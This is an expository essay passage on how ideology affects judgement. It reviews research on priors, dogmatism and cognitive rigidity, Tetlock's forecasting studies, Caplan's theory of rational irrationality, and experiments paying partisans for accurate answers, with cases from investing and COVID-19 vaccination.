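People can use Bayes' rule to work out how much to change a belief, but not to choose the belief they start with. If Nora's ideology leads her to start by giving a claim an 80 percent chance of being true, she can follow the rule perfectly and still have no good reason for starting at 80 percent.

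In *Skepticism Motivated*, the philosophers Carter and McKenna imagine a student named Tim who trusts whatever the people around him approve of. His family respects climate science, so he believes that humans are warming the planet. A second student has the same habits, but his family dismisses climate science, so he denies that humans are warming the planet. Tim's belief is true, and he has even heard good evidence for it. Carter and McKenna still doubt that his belief is justified, since he accepts the evidence only because his family approves of it and would have accepted bad evidence just as readily.

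Nobody can check climate science alone, and Carter and McKenna agree that deferring to others can be reasonable. But they think it depends on why Tim defers. If he has some reason to think his family is likely to be right about science, his belief is better justified than if he only wants their approval. When people take their views from their political side, each side will also tend to be wrong about different things. Carter and McKenna cite surveys in which Americans on the right were much less likely than those on the left to know that most scientists think global temperatures are rising, while those on the left were less likely to know that scientists consider deep burial of nuclear waste safe.

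A person's prior can also reflect old motives. Suppose Nora spent her twenties reading only articles that agreed with her, because she enjoyed them more. If she now reads every new study fairly, an experiment would find no motivated reasoning, but her starting belief would still reflect what she wanted to be true ten years ago. Little and Nunnari acknowledge that researchers can hardly ever detect a motive that has affected only people's priors. They add that such a motive does less harm in the long run, because people who read new evidence fairly should eventually converge. But this could take a very long time for someone who starts out 99.9 percent certain, and it may not happen at all if people can't agree on which sources are reliable.

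A prior that comes from an ideology can be justified, but only to the extent that the ideology's record supports it. If Nora has checked her outlook's record on housing as carefully as she would check a fixed principle's, and found it good, she may reasonably start at 80 percent. Otherwise, she should start closer to 50.

She should also check how many independent sources she has. Suppose she starts at 50 percent, and three friends each tell her about a study that supports the claim. If each friend read a different study like the one in the worked example, she should go up to about 93 percent. If they all read the same one, she should go up only to 70 percent. People who share an ideology tend to read the same authors and repeat the same examples, so she could easily mistake one study for three.

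## Whether the harm lies in the beliefs or in how rigidly they are held

Suppose Nora has a brother who shares her whole ideology, including her views on inherited wealth. When a good study finds that an inheritance tax did little to reduce inequality, Nora becomes somewhat less confident, while her brother only gets annoyed. If the harm to judgement comes from what an ideology claims, the two should make similar mistakes. If it comes from holding the ideology rigidly, her brother should judge worse than Nora, and about as badly as an equally stubborn libertarian.

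### Rokeach's closed mind

Psychologists first looked for rigid thinking among people with far-right views. *The Authoritarian Personality* (1950), by Theodor Adorno and colleagues, linked prejudice and sympathy for fascism to rigidity and a dislike of ambiguity. In 1948, Milton Rokeach had reported that prejudiced students were more rigid even at arithmetic. He gave students puzzles about measuring water. With jars that hold 21, 127 and 3 litres, for example, you can get 100 litres by filling the second jar, then pouring off enough to fill the first jar once and the third jar twice. After several puzzles that needed this method, the students got one with jars of 23, 49 and 3 litres and a target of 20. The same method works, but it is quicker to fill the first jar and pour off 3 litres. Prejudiced students were more likely to keep using the long method.

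Rokeach came to think that a scale designed to detect fascists would miss rigid people on the left. In the 1950s he developed a dogmatism scale meant to measure how people hold their beliefs, whatever those beliefs are. One item is the statement that probably only one of the world's philosophies is correct, which a communist, a Catholic and a nationalist could all accept. A small group of English communist students scored low on Adorno's fascism scale but high on Rokeach's.

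In *The Role of Flexibility in the Formation and Maintenance of Extreme Beliefs*, Deverson, Delfabbro and Balzan (2026) reviewed 43 studies. They found more support for Rokeach's view that strong believers of any kind think inflexibly than for the view that only people on the right do. But they thought many of the studies were weak or only indirectly relevant.

A questionnaire can't easily distinguish stubbornness from justified confidence. On modern dogmatism scales, people report whether they think their opinions are right and will stand the test of time, and someone with well-supported opinions might honestly say yes. Psychologists have therefore looked for signs of rigidity in nonpolitical tasks that have correct answers.

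### Card sorting and word puzzles

*Cognitive Inflexibility Predicts Extremist Attitudes* (Zmigrod, Rentfrow and Robbins, 2019) gave such tasks to 304 people in Britain and 743 in the United States. In one, participants matched cards by colour, shape or number, using feedback to work out which rule applied. After ten correct answers in a row the rule changed without warning, and inflexible people tended to keep using the old one. In another, participants saw three words, such as "cottage", "swiss" and "cake", and had to find a word that went with all of them ("cheese"). The Americans also listed uses for ordinary objects such as bricks, and scored higher if their uses fell into many different categories.

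Participants then said how far they would go for their country, including whether they would fight someone who insulted it or die to save a fellow citizen. The table shows how these answers correlated with flexibility on each task. A negative number means that less flexible people were more willing to do these things.

| Task | Fight (Britain) | Fight (US) | Die (Britain) | Die (US) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
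| Word puzzles | −.24 | −.23 | −.21 | −.07 |
| Card sorting | −.22 | −.13 | −.04 | −.005 |
| Uses for objects | not given | −.20 | not given | −.08 |

Even the largest of these correlations accounts for only about 6 percent of the variation in people's answers. If we picked two British participants at random, the one who did worse on the word puzzles would be more willing to fight about 58 percent of the time. Zmigrod and colleagues also report that their models explained 31 percent of the variation in willingness to die for the group, but most of that must be because people who would fight for their country are, unsurprisingly, also more willing to die for it.

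The results have only partly held up. When other researchers repeated the British study with 1,378 people, those who did worse on the word puzzles were again slightly more willing to fight and die. But card-sorting scores did not correlate with willingness to fight, and the more flexible card sorters were more willing to die. Less flexible people were also more willing to help their country in ordinary, peaceful ways, so inflexibility may have more to do with group loyalty in general than with extremism.

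*Extreme Democratic and Republican partisans display greater mental rigidity on cognitive tests* (Zmigrod, 2019) describes a similar pattern among strong supporters of both American parties. This is evidence about partisanship rather than ideology, and it may not be independent of the study of willingness to fight. The University of Cambridge reports a sample of 743 Americans, the same number as in that study, so these may well be the same people.

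Zmigrod's team later used a much larger set of measures, 37 cognitive tasks and 22 personality surveys, in a study summarised by *Pandora's Box*, a column in a psychiatry journal. Together, the measures predicted people's ideological attitudes 4 to 15 times better than demographics did. Conservatives and nationalists were more cautious when making quick visual judgements, while dogmatic people took in evidence more slowly and were more impulsive. So dogmatism and conservatism had different profiles, as Rokeach would have expected.

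None of these studies shows what causes what. A person who finds it hard to switch between rules may be attracted to a doctrine that never changes. But years in a strict movement might also make someone less flexible, and the University of Cambridge's *Susceptible to dogmatism?* treats the direction as an open question. A third factor could produce both. For example, the word puzzles probably depend on vocabulary as well as flexibility, and people with large vocabularies may be less keen on fighting for reasons unrelated to flexibility. Zmigrod has called for studies that follow people over time. Testing teenagers before they join any movement, and again ten years later, would help separate the first two explanations.

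### Dogmatic people and their own mistakes

Rollwage, Dolan and Fleming (2018), in *Metacognitive Failure as a Feature of Those Holding Radical Beliefs*, studied whether dogmatic people can tell when they are wrong, which is a different question from whether they are overconfident. Suppose two people each answer 70 out of 100 questions correctly. One says she is 90 percent sure whenever she is right and 60 percent sure whenever she is wrong. The other says she is 80 percent sure every time. They are about equally overconfident, because their average confidence is almost the same (81 and 80 percent), but only the first can use her confidence to tell which answers she should check.

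In one study, 381 American adults, and in a second, 417, judged which of two flickering patches had more dots and said how confident they were. The researchers adjusted the difficulty so that everyone got about 71 percent right, and paid people more if their confidence matched their accuracy. Participants also filled in questionnaires on politics, from which the researchers calculated a score for dogmatism and intolerance of other views. People at both ends of the political spectrum scored higher than people in the middle.

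Dogmatic participants were as good at judging dots as everyone else and no more confident overall, but their confidence was a poorer guide to whether they were right. The standardised effect was −.12 in the first study and −.13 in the second, where −1 would be a perfect negative relationship. Dogmatism therefore explained about 1 percent of the variation in how well participants' confidence tracked their accuracy. In a randomly chosen pair of participants, the more dogmatic one's confidence would be the poorer guide about 54 percent of the time.

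In another task, participants saw a second, helpful display of dots after they had chosen but before they gave their confidence. This raised dogmatic people's confidence about as much as other people's when their choice had been right, but lowered it less when their choice had been wrong (effects of −.15 and −.10). According to the model that fitted best, dogmatic people read the second display correctly but gave some extra credit to an option simply because they had chosen it, and the new evidence had to overcome that credit too.

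Motivated reasoning of the usual kind can't explain this result, because nobody has a cherished belief about dots. The result also separates how people hold their beliefs from what they believe. Conservatives were slightly more overconfident than liberals about the dots, but they were no worse at recognizing their mistakes.

*Dogmatism manifests in lowered information search under uncertainty* (Schulz, Rollwage and colleagues, 2020) used the same kind of dots to study whether people look for more evidence when they need it. After a first guess, participants could spend 5 or 20 points to see a clearer version of the display. They then gave a final answer, which earned 100 points if correct.

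The second look is worth more to people who are less sure of their first guess. Suppose someone could answer correctly 80 percent of the time from the second, clearer display alone. If she is only 55 percent sure of her first guess, looking again raises her expected winnings from 55 points to 80, so even the expensive look is worth buying. If she is 70 percent sure, it adds 10 points, and she should buy only the cheap one. If she is 95 percent sure, she should keep her first guess whatever the second display shows, so she should save her points.

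Schulz and colleagues found that dogmatic participants bought less information. The effect was −.15 among the first 370 people, −.10 among another 364, and −.12 when the two samples were combined. The difference was greatest when people were unsure, which is when the information was most valuable. Dogmatic people therefore got slightly fewer final answers right and earned less. Left-right position had no detectable effect on how much information people bought, and political extremity had no consistent effect. *Rational inference strategies and the genesis of polarization and extremism* reports a separate experiment in which dogmatic people also searched less.

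Schulz and colleagues point out that searching less can be sensible in real life. In the experiment, participants knew that the second display would be helpful, but a voter who distrusts most newspapers may reasonably stop after reading one she trusts. The effects are also small, about the same size as those in Rollwage's experiments. Both teams suggest that a slight reluctance to check or reconsider could add up over thousands of decisions. This is plausible, but neither team followed participants for long enough to find out.

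A large study suggests that dogmatism and extreme opinions overlap less than people often assume, so it makes sense to separate the two. In *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity* (2026), researchers with rival theories about whether the right, the extremes or neither side is more rigid agreed on a test in advance. They measured rigidity by how little people changed their beliefs in response to evidence. Marginal Revolution's *Who exactly is rigid again?* (2025) quotes the summary, which reports that among 6,181 Americans, conservatives were more rigid than liberals by only about a twentieth of a standard deviation. PsyPost's *Are conservatives more rigid thinkers?* reports that, in the first of the two studies, a one standard deviation increase in conservatism or extremism changed people's updating by less than 1.5 points on a 200-point scale.

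Shauna Bowes, one of the researchers, thinks earlier studies found larger effects partly because their measures of rigidity included political content. If a questionnaire counts respect for tradition as a sign of rigidity, conservatives will look rigid however they respond to evidence. With a politically neutral measure, extreme views barely predict how someone will respond to new evidence.

### Overconfidence and extreme opinions

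In *Overconfidence in Political Behavior* (2015), the economists Pietro Ortoleva and Erik Snowberg proposed an explanation for how a person who responds normally to evidence could end up with extreme views. In their model, people learn about politics from experience, the media and conversations, but don't realise how much these sources overlap. They treat repeated information as new, like someone who mistakes one study for three. As a result, their opinions move in the direction the evidence points, but too far, and they become too sure of them.

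Ortoleva and Snowberg tested the model by surveying more than 3,000 Americans about unemployment and inflation and asking how confident they were in their answers. Respondents counted as overconfident if they were surer than others whose answers were about as accurate. As the model predicted, overconfident respondents had more extreme ideologies, identified more strongly with a party and were more likely to vote.

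The survey can't rule out that ideology causes overconfidence. A person with a strong ideology may have a ready answer to every question about the economy, and feel sure of it for that reason. The findings also don't match Rollwage's exactly, since his dogmatic participants were not overconfident. One reason may be that questions about unemployment are closer to politics than questions about dots. Another is that Ortoleva and Snowberg studied extreme opinions, while Rollwage studied dogmatic ones. Someone who has counted the same evidence several times holds her opinion too strongly, but she may drop it readily if a friend points out the mistake.

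### Open-mindedness compared with liberalism

The psychologists Keith Stanovich and Maggie Toplak directly compared how people hold their beliefs with what they believe. They measured actively open-minded thinking, the habit of looking for reasons against one's own view and taking them seriously. Their scale has 13 items, including one on whether changing your mind is a sign of weakness. They avoided the word "belief" in the items because religious people tend to think it refers to their faith and then score lower.

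*Actively open-minded thinking protects against political extremism better than liberal ideology* (Dolan, 2026) describes a survey of 682 American adults. The main paper on the survey appeared in *Thinking & Reasoning*, and *Trust and Contested Beliefs* (Stanovich and Toplak) gives detailed results from what seems to be the same survey. Participants judged a mixture of real conspiracies and false ones that years of investigation have failed to support, such as the claim that the September 11 attacks were an inside job. Their ability to tell the two apart correlated at .362 with open-minded thinking and .211 with liberalism.

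Liberals also tended to be more open-minded (a correlation of .356), so part of their advantage may come from that. If we use both traits to predict scores, these three correlations imply a weight of about .33 for open-mindedness and .09 for liberalism, so open-mindedness clearly mattered more. Stanovich told Dolan that being liberal without being open-minded is no advantage at all, which goes slightly too far for this test.

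Open-minded people were better at telling real conspiracies from false ones, mainly because they rejected more of the false ones. They were hardly more likely than others to accept the real ones (a correlation of .041). Generally suspicious people accepted more of both.

Stanovich and Toplak also asked about nine doubtful claims that they expected to appeal to liberals. One was that most living white Americans are descended from people who owned slaves in America, and about 46 percent of participants agreed. Liberals were more likely to agree than conservatives (a correlation of .230), but open-minded people were less likely to agree than others (−.176). Liberalism had a significant positive correlation with agreement on all nine claims, and open-mindedness on none.

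These results also show that the content of people's beliefs matters. On eight of the nine claims, liberalism was more strongly related to people's answers than open-mindedness was. That is partly because Stanovich and Toplak chose claims that would appeal to liberals, and studying conservatives would require a different set. But the results fit the plausible view that a person's ideology affects which false claims appeal to her, while her open-mindedness affects how easily she believes them.

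The open-mindedness scale relies on what people say about good thinking, and some may describe themselves as more open-minded than they are. People who know more history might also be more likely both to reject false conspiracies and to give open-minded answers about evidence. PsyPost's *A simple cognitive vaccine can make you more resistant to misinformation* describes two experiments that help test whether open-minded thinking is itself a cause. Participants who read a short message encouraging it were better at telling real news from fake. Open-minded thinking therefore seems to have some effect, though the reduction in conspiracy beliefs was smaller in the second experiment.

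### Tetlock's experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied political and economic forecasts, which are closer to the decisions governments make than judgments about dots or conspiracy theories are. Over about twenty years, he collected some 28,000 predictions from 284 experts whose work involved such forecasting, including economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists. He published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005).

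Tetlock became interested in political forecasting in the 1980s. In *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs*, Tetlock (2007) recalled that liberals had been sure Ronald Reagan was dangerous, while conservatives had been sure the Soviet Union was permanent. When Mikhail Gorbachev began his reforms, both sides explained why they had been right all along. Tetlock wanted predictions that nobody could reinterpret afterwards.

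*About this Issue* (2011), an essay by Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner in the Cato Institute's online magazine, Cato Unbound, says the experts were asked, among other things, whether inflation would rise, fall or stay the same, whether a Republican or a Democrat would win the presidential election, and whether there would be open war on the Korean peninsula. Many questions had three possible answers, and the experts gave a probability for each answer.

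A common way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and what happened, counting an event as 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. Suppose two forecasters share an ideology and lean the same way on three events in Nora's city, but one is much surer than the other:

| Event | Did it happen? | Bold forecaster | Squared error | Cautious forecaster | Squared error |
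|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rents rise by more than 5 percent | Yes | 95% | 0.0025 | 70% | 0.09 |
| The mayor wins re-election | No | 95% | 0.9025 | 60% | 0.36 |
| The council adopts a rent cap | No | 5% | 0.0025 | 30% | 0.09 |
| Brier score | | | 0.30 | | 0.18 |

Both were on the right side twice and the wrong side once. But the bold forecaster scored worse than the 0.25 someone would get by saying 50 percent every time. If the mayor had won, the bold forecaster would have scored almost zero and easily beaten the cautious one. In general, saying 95 percent scores better than saying 70 percent only if the forecaster is right more than 82.5 percent of the time.

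Tetlock's main measures build on this score and separate calibration from discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't.

Collins notes in *Expert Political Judgment* that the experts had an average of 12 years' experience in their fields, but their predictions were barely better than if they had given each of three possible outcomes a 33 percent chance. They did better than a group of Berkeley undergraduates.

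To find out why some experts did better than others, Tetlock gave them a questionnaire about how they thought. It asked, for example, whether they could usually see how both sides in a conflict might be right. He used their answers to place them on a scale between two types that the philosopher Isaiah Berlin had named after a line of Greek poetry. Hedgehogs explain most things with one big theory, which might be Marxist or libertarian, and are confident in the result. Foxes combine many smaller ideas, doubt grand theories and say "however" a lot. The table gives their scores as Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* reports them, on a measure where higher is better and the average expert scores zero:

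| Forecaster | Score |
|---|---|
| Hedgehogs | −0.025 |
| Random guessing | −0.01 |
| Foxes | 0.015 |
| Simple rule that cautiously extends recent trends | 0.035 |
| More advanced statistical models | 0.07 |

Tetlock concluded that "how you think matters more than what you think." Liberals did about as well as conservatives, and optimists about as well as pessimists. But the best foxes predicted about 20 percent of the variation in outcomes, and the worst hedgehogs less than 7 percent. The statistical models predicted 47 percent on average.

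Hedgehogs did worse in their own fields than outside them, perhaps because knowing more facts gave them more ways to defend their theory. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, reports that when hedgehogs were wrong, in some exercises they changed their beliefs in the opposite direction from the one their own earlier estimates required. Foxes were less likely to misremember their predictions, which helps in learning from mistakes.

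Tetlock found that neither the left nor the right had a general advantage in forecasting, but this is weaker evidence than it looks that the content of beliefs doesn't matter. Content must matter on any particular question, because a very rigid person will be right whenever her theory is right. Tetlock averaged over thousands of questions about many countries. If left-wing theories were right about half of them and right-wing theories about the other half, the two sides would have equal scores even if ideology had strongly affected every answer. Equal scores on that mixture of questions don't show that a socialist and a libertarian would forecast the effects of a particular rent cap equally well.

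The effect of extreme political views also depended on thinking style. They made little difference to foxes, but hedgehogs with extreme views did far worse than moderate ones. So an extreme ideology need not harm a forecaster who treats it as one idea among several. Hedgehogs are rigid, but they also rely on a single theory for everything. Nora might be willing to change her mind about inheritance and still use it to explain rents, wars and elections, so Tetlock's results are a warning to her as well as to her brother.

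More openness didn't always improve predictions. Tetlock had some experts imagine a range of futures before they made their predictions. Hedgehogs dismissed the futures that didn't fit their theories, and their scores stayed the same. Foxes took all of them seriously, gave too much probability to unlikely events, and did worse.

### Was the test fair to hedgehogs?

The economist John Cochrane argued in 2011 that Tetlock had asked the wrong questions. He thought nobody can reliably predict whether there will be a recession next year, but people can use a good theory to predict what will follow if the government takes a particular action. Hedgehogs should therefore do well at conditional forecasts, such as how much revenue a higher tax would raise.

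In *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (Cato Unbound, 2011), Gardner and Tetlock reply that this deserves a test but is hard to test well. If a government adopts something close to the policy and the predicted result doesn't follow, the forecaster can say it wasn't quite the policy she meant. The experts Tetlock studied had often made such excuses. They add that experts are no better at predicting policy changes than at predicting their consequences. That seems beside the point, since an economist could know what a tax would do without knowing whether parliament will pass it.

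The economist Robin Hanson thought the objection could be tested. In Cato Unbound's *Designing Fair Tests for the Hedgehogs*, he suggested collecting many conditional forecasts and scoring only those whose conditions come true. If one in five does, researchers need to collect five times as many forecasts as they want to score. Hanson found it "a bit suspicious" that neither Cochrane nor Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, a political scientist who forecasts with game theory, had offered to help design or take part in such a study.

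Bueno de Mesquita answered in *The Tests Are Underway* (Cato Unbound, 2011) that he had never been reluctant to let others test his method. Hanson replied in *Forecasting Tournaments Should Cast a Wider Net* (Cato Unbound, 2011) that a contest between about six quantitative methods wouldn't settle the matter, because most of the entrants were probably hedgehogs. Bueno de Mesquita's own method may mix the hedgehog and fox styles, since it applies a single theory of bargaining to facts from specialists on each country. Gardner and Tetlock wanted to know whether it could beat a simple average of those specialists' forecasts.

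Gardner and Tetlock thought a better defence of hedgehogs was that they sometimes predict dramatic events that foxes miss. Tetlock's examples are the civil war in Yugoslavia, Iraq's invasion of Kuwait and the collapse of the internet bubble. But hedgehogs also predicted a global depression and a nuclear attack by a developing country. Whether the successes justify the false alarms depends on how harmful it is to miss an event compared with raising a false alarm, which the Brier score doesn't account for.

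### What the later tournaments added

Tetlock studied his volunteer experts without trying to change how they thought, so he couldn't tell whether thinking like a fox made people more accurate or whether accurate people tended to think like foxes. From 2011 to 2015, an American intelligence research agency ran a forecasting tournament that allowed better tests. Five teams competed, and Tetlock's, the Good Judgment Project, began with about 2,400 volunteers.

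Tetlock's team won a forecasting tournament. *Superforecasting* (2015), by Tetlock and Gardner, reports that about an hour of training in probability and common biases made forecasters roughly 10 percent more accurate over the following year. Because the researchers assigned the training at random, it must have caused the improvement. So people can learn to forecast better without changing their politics, though open-mindedness was only one of several skills the training taught.

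*The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, reports that the best forecasters in a tournament were more open-minded than the others, but also scored higher on intelligence tests, knew more about politics and updated their forecasts more often. Their accuracy therefore can't be attributed to open-mindedness alone. In *Teams of foxes make the best forecasts, but expert hedgehogs can help*, Kay (2016) argues that governments and businesses still prefer the stories of hedgehogs, who interpret events through one big idea, and may have good reason to.

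Cochrane's objection remains open. Most of the tournament's questions concerned events in the coming months, because the organisers had to be able to score them. A forecaster could do very well on such questions by noticing that most things don't change quickly. She would need a different kind of knowledge to predict how many homes a city would have in ten years with and without a rent cap imposed now.

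## What happens when mistakes are costly

Tetlock's experts rarely lost jobs or money when their forecasts failed, and most people in the experiments on motivated reasoning lost little or nothing by being wrong. Voters are in the same position, and the economist Bryan Caplan thinks this is why they hold biased beliefs. If he is right, we may learn little from those experiments about how the same people judge when a mistake could harm their own savings or health.

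### Caplan's theory

Downs explained why voters learn so little about politics. Caplan (2001), in *Rational Ignorance versus Rational Irrationality*, argued that ignorance can't explain why they are also biased and very sure of themselves. Someone who knows little about foreign trade should be unsure whether tariffs help. And if voters guessed, their errors would mostly cancel out. If 90 percent of a large electorate voted by tossing coins, each of two candidates would get about 45 percent of the total vote from them, and the informed 10 percent would decide the election.

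Voters' errors seem to lean in one direction. Caplan's *Economists Versus the Public on Economic Policy* describes a 1996 survey of 250 economists and 1,510 other Americans. The two groups gave significantly different answers to 34 of the 37 questions. The public worried much more about imports and about machines taking jobs. Only 26 percent of the public attributed that year's jump in oil prices to supply and demand, compared with 89 percent of economists. Adjusting for party and ideology did not shrink the differences. Economists can be wrong too, but if they are mostly right on these questions, the public's errors don't cancel out.

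Caplan's explanation is that people enjoy some beliefs more than others, and hold on to an enjoyable false belief when it does them little harm. He calls this rational irrationality. A surgeon might like to think that he operates just as well when drunk, but acting on that belief would soon lose him his patients and get him sued. He can be wrong about tariffs with little consequence to himself. Caplan wrote on History News Network that people choose to be less irrational when irrationality harms them more, just as they buy fewer pears when the price goes up.

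The price of a false political belief is tiny because one vote hardly ever decides an election:

net gain from the belief = pleasure of holding it − (chance that her vote decides the election × her loss if the bad policy wins)

In Caplan's example, believing in tariffs gives each voter $10 worth of pleasure, and tariffs would cost each of them $1,000. If a voter has a one in a million chance of deciding the election, the belief costs her an expected tenth of a cent. The pleasure outweighs the expected cost as long as that chance is below 1 percent. But if every voter makes the same choice, the tariffs pass and each of them ends up $990 worse off, even though each was instrumentally rational in holding an epistemically irrational belief.

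The political theorist Jeffrey Friedman objected in Cato Unbound's *Irrationality, or Just Plain Ignorance?* (2006) that voters may not know any economics. People can't refuse to follow an argument they have never heard. Ignorance needn't produce random errors either, since the news covers factories that close because of imports but not the shirts that imports make cheaper.

The two explanations predict different things when mistakes become expensive. If Nora is indulging a pleasant belief about rent caps, she should drop it, or at least doubt it, once her savings are invested in a building firm. If she is ignorant, having more money at stake will help only if she has time to learn. Caplan's prediction requires that the person who makes the mistake bears the cost and senses it. He assumes that people have, on some level, an accurate idea of what their false beliefs would cost them.

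### Paying people for correct answers

The simplest test is to pay people for correct answers. In *You Cannot be Serious*, Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015) asked national samples of Americans in 2004 and 2008 about economic facts such as the unemployment rate, the federal debt and the share of people without health insurance. Because George W. Bush was president, Republicans could flatter their party by making things sound better than they were, and Democrats by making them sound worse. The researchers measured bias as the percentage of answers that erred in favour of the respondent's own party, minus the percentage that erred the other way.

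Bias was 11.5 points among people who received no payment for correct answers. It was 6.1 points among those who earned $1 or $2 for each one. So payment removed almost half of it, although the estimate is imprecise, and the true reduction could be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly all of it. In 2008 the researchers also tried telling a third group, without offering any money, that it was really important to answer accurately:

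| Group in 2008 | Errors favouring own party | Correct | Errors favouring the other party | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No payment or request | 38.3% | 33.2% | 28.4% | 10 points |
| $2 per correct answer | 34.1% | 35.7% | 30.3% | 4 points |
| Request to be accurate | 34.9% | 33.5% | 31.6% | 3 points |

The request worked as well as the money. This is hard for Caplan to explain, because the request did not change what people lost by answering wrongly. Perhaps people had used the questions to say what they thought of the president, and stopped when someone told them that the questions had right answers.

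In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015) ran two similar experiments with questions such as whether inflation rose under Ronald Reagan. Paying people for correct answers shrank the gap between Democrats and Republicans by about 55 percent in one experiment and 60 percent in the other. These percentages are probably a little too high, because they cover only the questions on which unpaid Democrats and Republicans differed, and some of those differences would have arisen by chance and disappeared in any second group, paid or not.

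In the second experiment, Bullock and colleagues also paid some people for admitting that they didn't know. Suppose a Democrat has no idea which of three answers is right. If a correct answer earns a dollar, each guess is worth 33 cents on average, so she may as well pick the one that makes Republicans look bad. If she could also get 50 cents for saying "don't know", the partisan guess would cost her 17 cents on average. With both kinds of payment, the gap between the parties was about 80 percent smaller than with no payment.

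Later experiments have usually found smaller effects. PoliSciData's *Partisan 'Cheerleading' Accounts For About a Quarter of Survey Bias* summarises political scientist Matthew Graham's reanalysis of 44 studies that used payments, requests and other methods to get more candid answers. On average, these methods reduced the difference between the parties from 19 percent of the answer scale to 14 percent.

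### Insincere answers or better thinking?

Bullock and colleagues suggest that many partisans know or suspect the truth but give another answer to show support for their side. In a blog post, *The Myth of the Rational Voter*, Caplan replied that their results fit his theory equally well, because partisans may believe their answers but think harder when a mistake costs them money. He finds it implausible that so many self-righteous people are lying.

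The table suggests a third possibility, that most people were probably guessing and, without a request to be accurate, guessed in their own party's favour. If they had known the right answers and hidden them, the request should have increased the number of correct answers. It barely did, but people's errors became more evenly balanced between the parties. The effect of paying for "don't know" also fits this explanation.

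But some people did have relevant knowledge. In both surveys, respondents had only about a minute to answer each question, so they had little chance to learn anything new. Payment nevertheless raised the share of correct answers from 32 to 37 percent. The reduction in bias came from people who knew a lot about politics, while payments and requests made no difference to people who knew little. Caplan's theory therefore seems to fit the more knowledgeable group better, and Friedman's objection the less knowledgeable one. Graham's reanalysis complicates this. Cheerleading and lazy thinking would both predict larger effects among better-educated people and stronger partisans, but the reanalysis did not find them.

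Researchers also disagree about what these experiments mean for democracy. Prior and colleagues think they are good news, because people who can recognise unwelcome facts can use them when they vote. Caplan answers that nobody pays voters for being right, so an election resembles the unpaid condition. His argument is the stronger one if the bias comes from lazy guessing, because voters have no more reason to guess carefully in the voting booth than in an unpaid survey. If the bias comes from cheerleading, voters might still act on what they privately know, or they might use their votes to show support for their party.

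Paying people for correct answers improves their accuracy much less when they trust the source of their error. *Partisan reasoning in a high stakes environment* describes a survey of 1,447 American partisans in July 2020, with five questions about COVID-19. One was whether scientists generally agreed that the drug hydroxychloroquine worked as a treatment. Before each question, people chose an article to read from one of five sources, including Fox News or Breitbart, the *Huffington Post* and a health expert. Without payment, the share of correct answers differed between the parties by an average of 29 percentage points. Offering 25 cents per correct answer raised accuracy by 1 point, and offering a dollar raised it by 3.

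People also chose much the same sources whether or not they were paid for being right. Republicans were 34 points more likely than Democrats to choose a right-leaning outlet. If partisans had picked outlets only to cheer for their party, payment should have led some of them to switch to a source they considered more reliable. It seems they already considered their own outlet reliable. *Partisan Gaps in Political Information and Information‐Seeking Behavior* (Peterson and Iyengar, 2021) similarly found that cheerleading accounts for part of the gap between the parties on other topics, but that most of the gap remains when people are paid for correct answers.

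### Investors and shoppers

People risk far more than a dollar when they invest. In *Belief Disagreement and Portfolio Choice* (2022), Meeuwis, Parker and colleagues studied the accounts of millions of American households around the 2016 presidential election. They inferred each household's likely politics from campaign donations in its area. After Donald Trump won, likely Republicans moved money into shares, while likely Democrats moved money into safer investments. Both groups had seen the same news, and the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for things like local industries and the risk to people's incomes.

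Most investors did not change their portfolios after the election, but a small share made large changes. Partisanship therefore had little effect on the average household's portfolio, though some people bet a lot of money on their view of the new president. The effect was stronger among people who had traded more before the election, so frequent trading had not eliminated it.

American shares rose strongly in 2017, and Democrats who had sold theirs missed the gain. It is hard to call this a mistake, though, because one good year doesn't prove that the risk was small. The study does show that many partisan expectations are sincere. PsyPost reports that Graham reached a similar conclusion about the 2024 election, after which Democrats and Republicans swapped their opinions of the economy. He thinks they swapped because their judgement changed, not because they were exaggerating.

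In *Partisan Bias, Economic Expectations, and Household Spending*, Mian, Sufi and Khoshkhou (2023) found that people became much more optimistic about the economy when their party won the White House, but records of car purchases and credit card spending showed no corresponding change. However, Prior and colleagues cite earlier work by Alan Gerber and Gregory Huber that found consumption rose after an election in areas where the winner had many supporters. If Mian and colleagues are right, most households were more careful with their money than with their opinions, as Caplan would predict. But households may also buy things for reasons unrelated to their view of the national economy, such as replacing a car that has broken down.

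### COVID-19 vaccines

A false belief about vaccines could be fatal. By May 2021 every American adult could get a COVID-19 vaccine, and there was already strong evidence that the vaccines prevented deaths. Many more Republicans than Democrats declined them.

Wallace, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Schwartz (2023), in *Excess Death Rates for Republican and Democratic Registered Voters in Florida and Ohio During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, linked about 538,000 deaths between 2018 and 2021 to voter registrations from 2017. They calculated how many people of each party and age would normally have died, and how far actual deaths exceeded that number. Before vaccines were open to all adults, the excess was about the same in both parties (0.9 percentage points lower among Republicans, which could easily be chance). Afterwards it was 7.7 points higher among Republicans, or 43 percent higher in relative terms.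 These figures imply that, in this later period, deaths were about 18 percent above the expected number among Democrats and about 26 percent above it among Republicans.

The researchers didn't know who had been vaccinated, so they couldn't show directly that refusing vaccines caused the gap. Republicans may also have worn masks less or gone out more. But such habits would probably also have produced a gap before vaccines arrived, and the later gap was larger in counties where fewer people had been vaccinated. The gap was much clearer in Ohio than in Florida, and nobody has fully explained why.

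Caplan could point out that the risk depended on age. A healthy 25-year-old was very unlikely to die of COVID-19 with or without a vaccine, so a false belief about vaccines put him in little danger. Surveys in 2021 by KFF, an American health research organisation, found that older Republicans were much more likely to be vaccinated than younger ones, as his theory predicts. But most of the people who die in any year are old, and it is hard to believe that thousands of them accepted a substantial risk of death for the pleasure of agreeing with their party. More likely, they thought that the vaccine was more dangerous than the virus, or that the virus was no worse than flu. If so, they were not deterred by the risk of going unvaccinated because they had misjudged it.

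This is a problem for Caplan's assumption that people sense how much harm their false beliefs do. His drunk surgeon can easily see the danger, because everyone he trusts would tell him about it. A retired Republican in Ohio might have heard from his friends, his favourite presenter and his congressman that the vaccine was unnecessary. He would have needed to doubt all of them before the stakes gave him any reason to reconsider.

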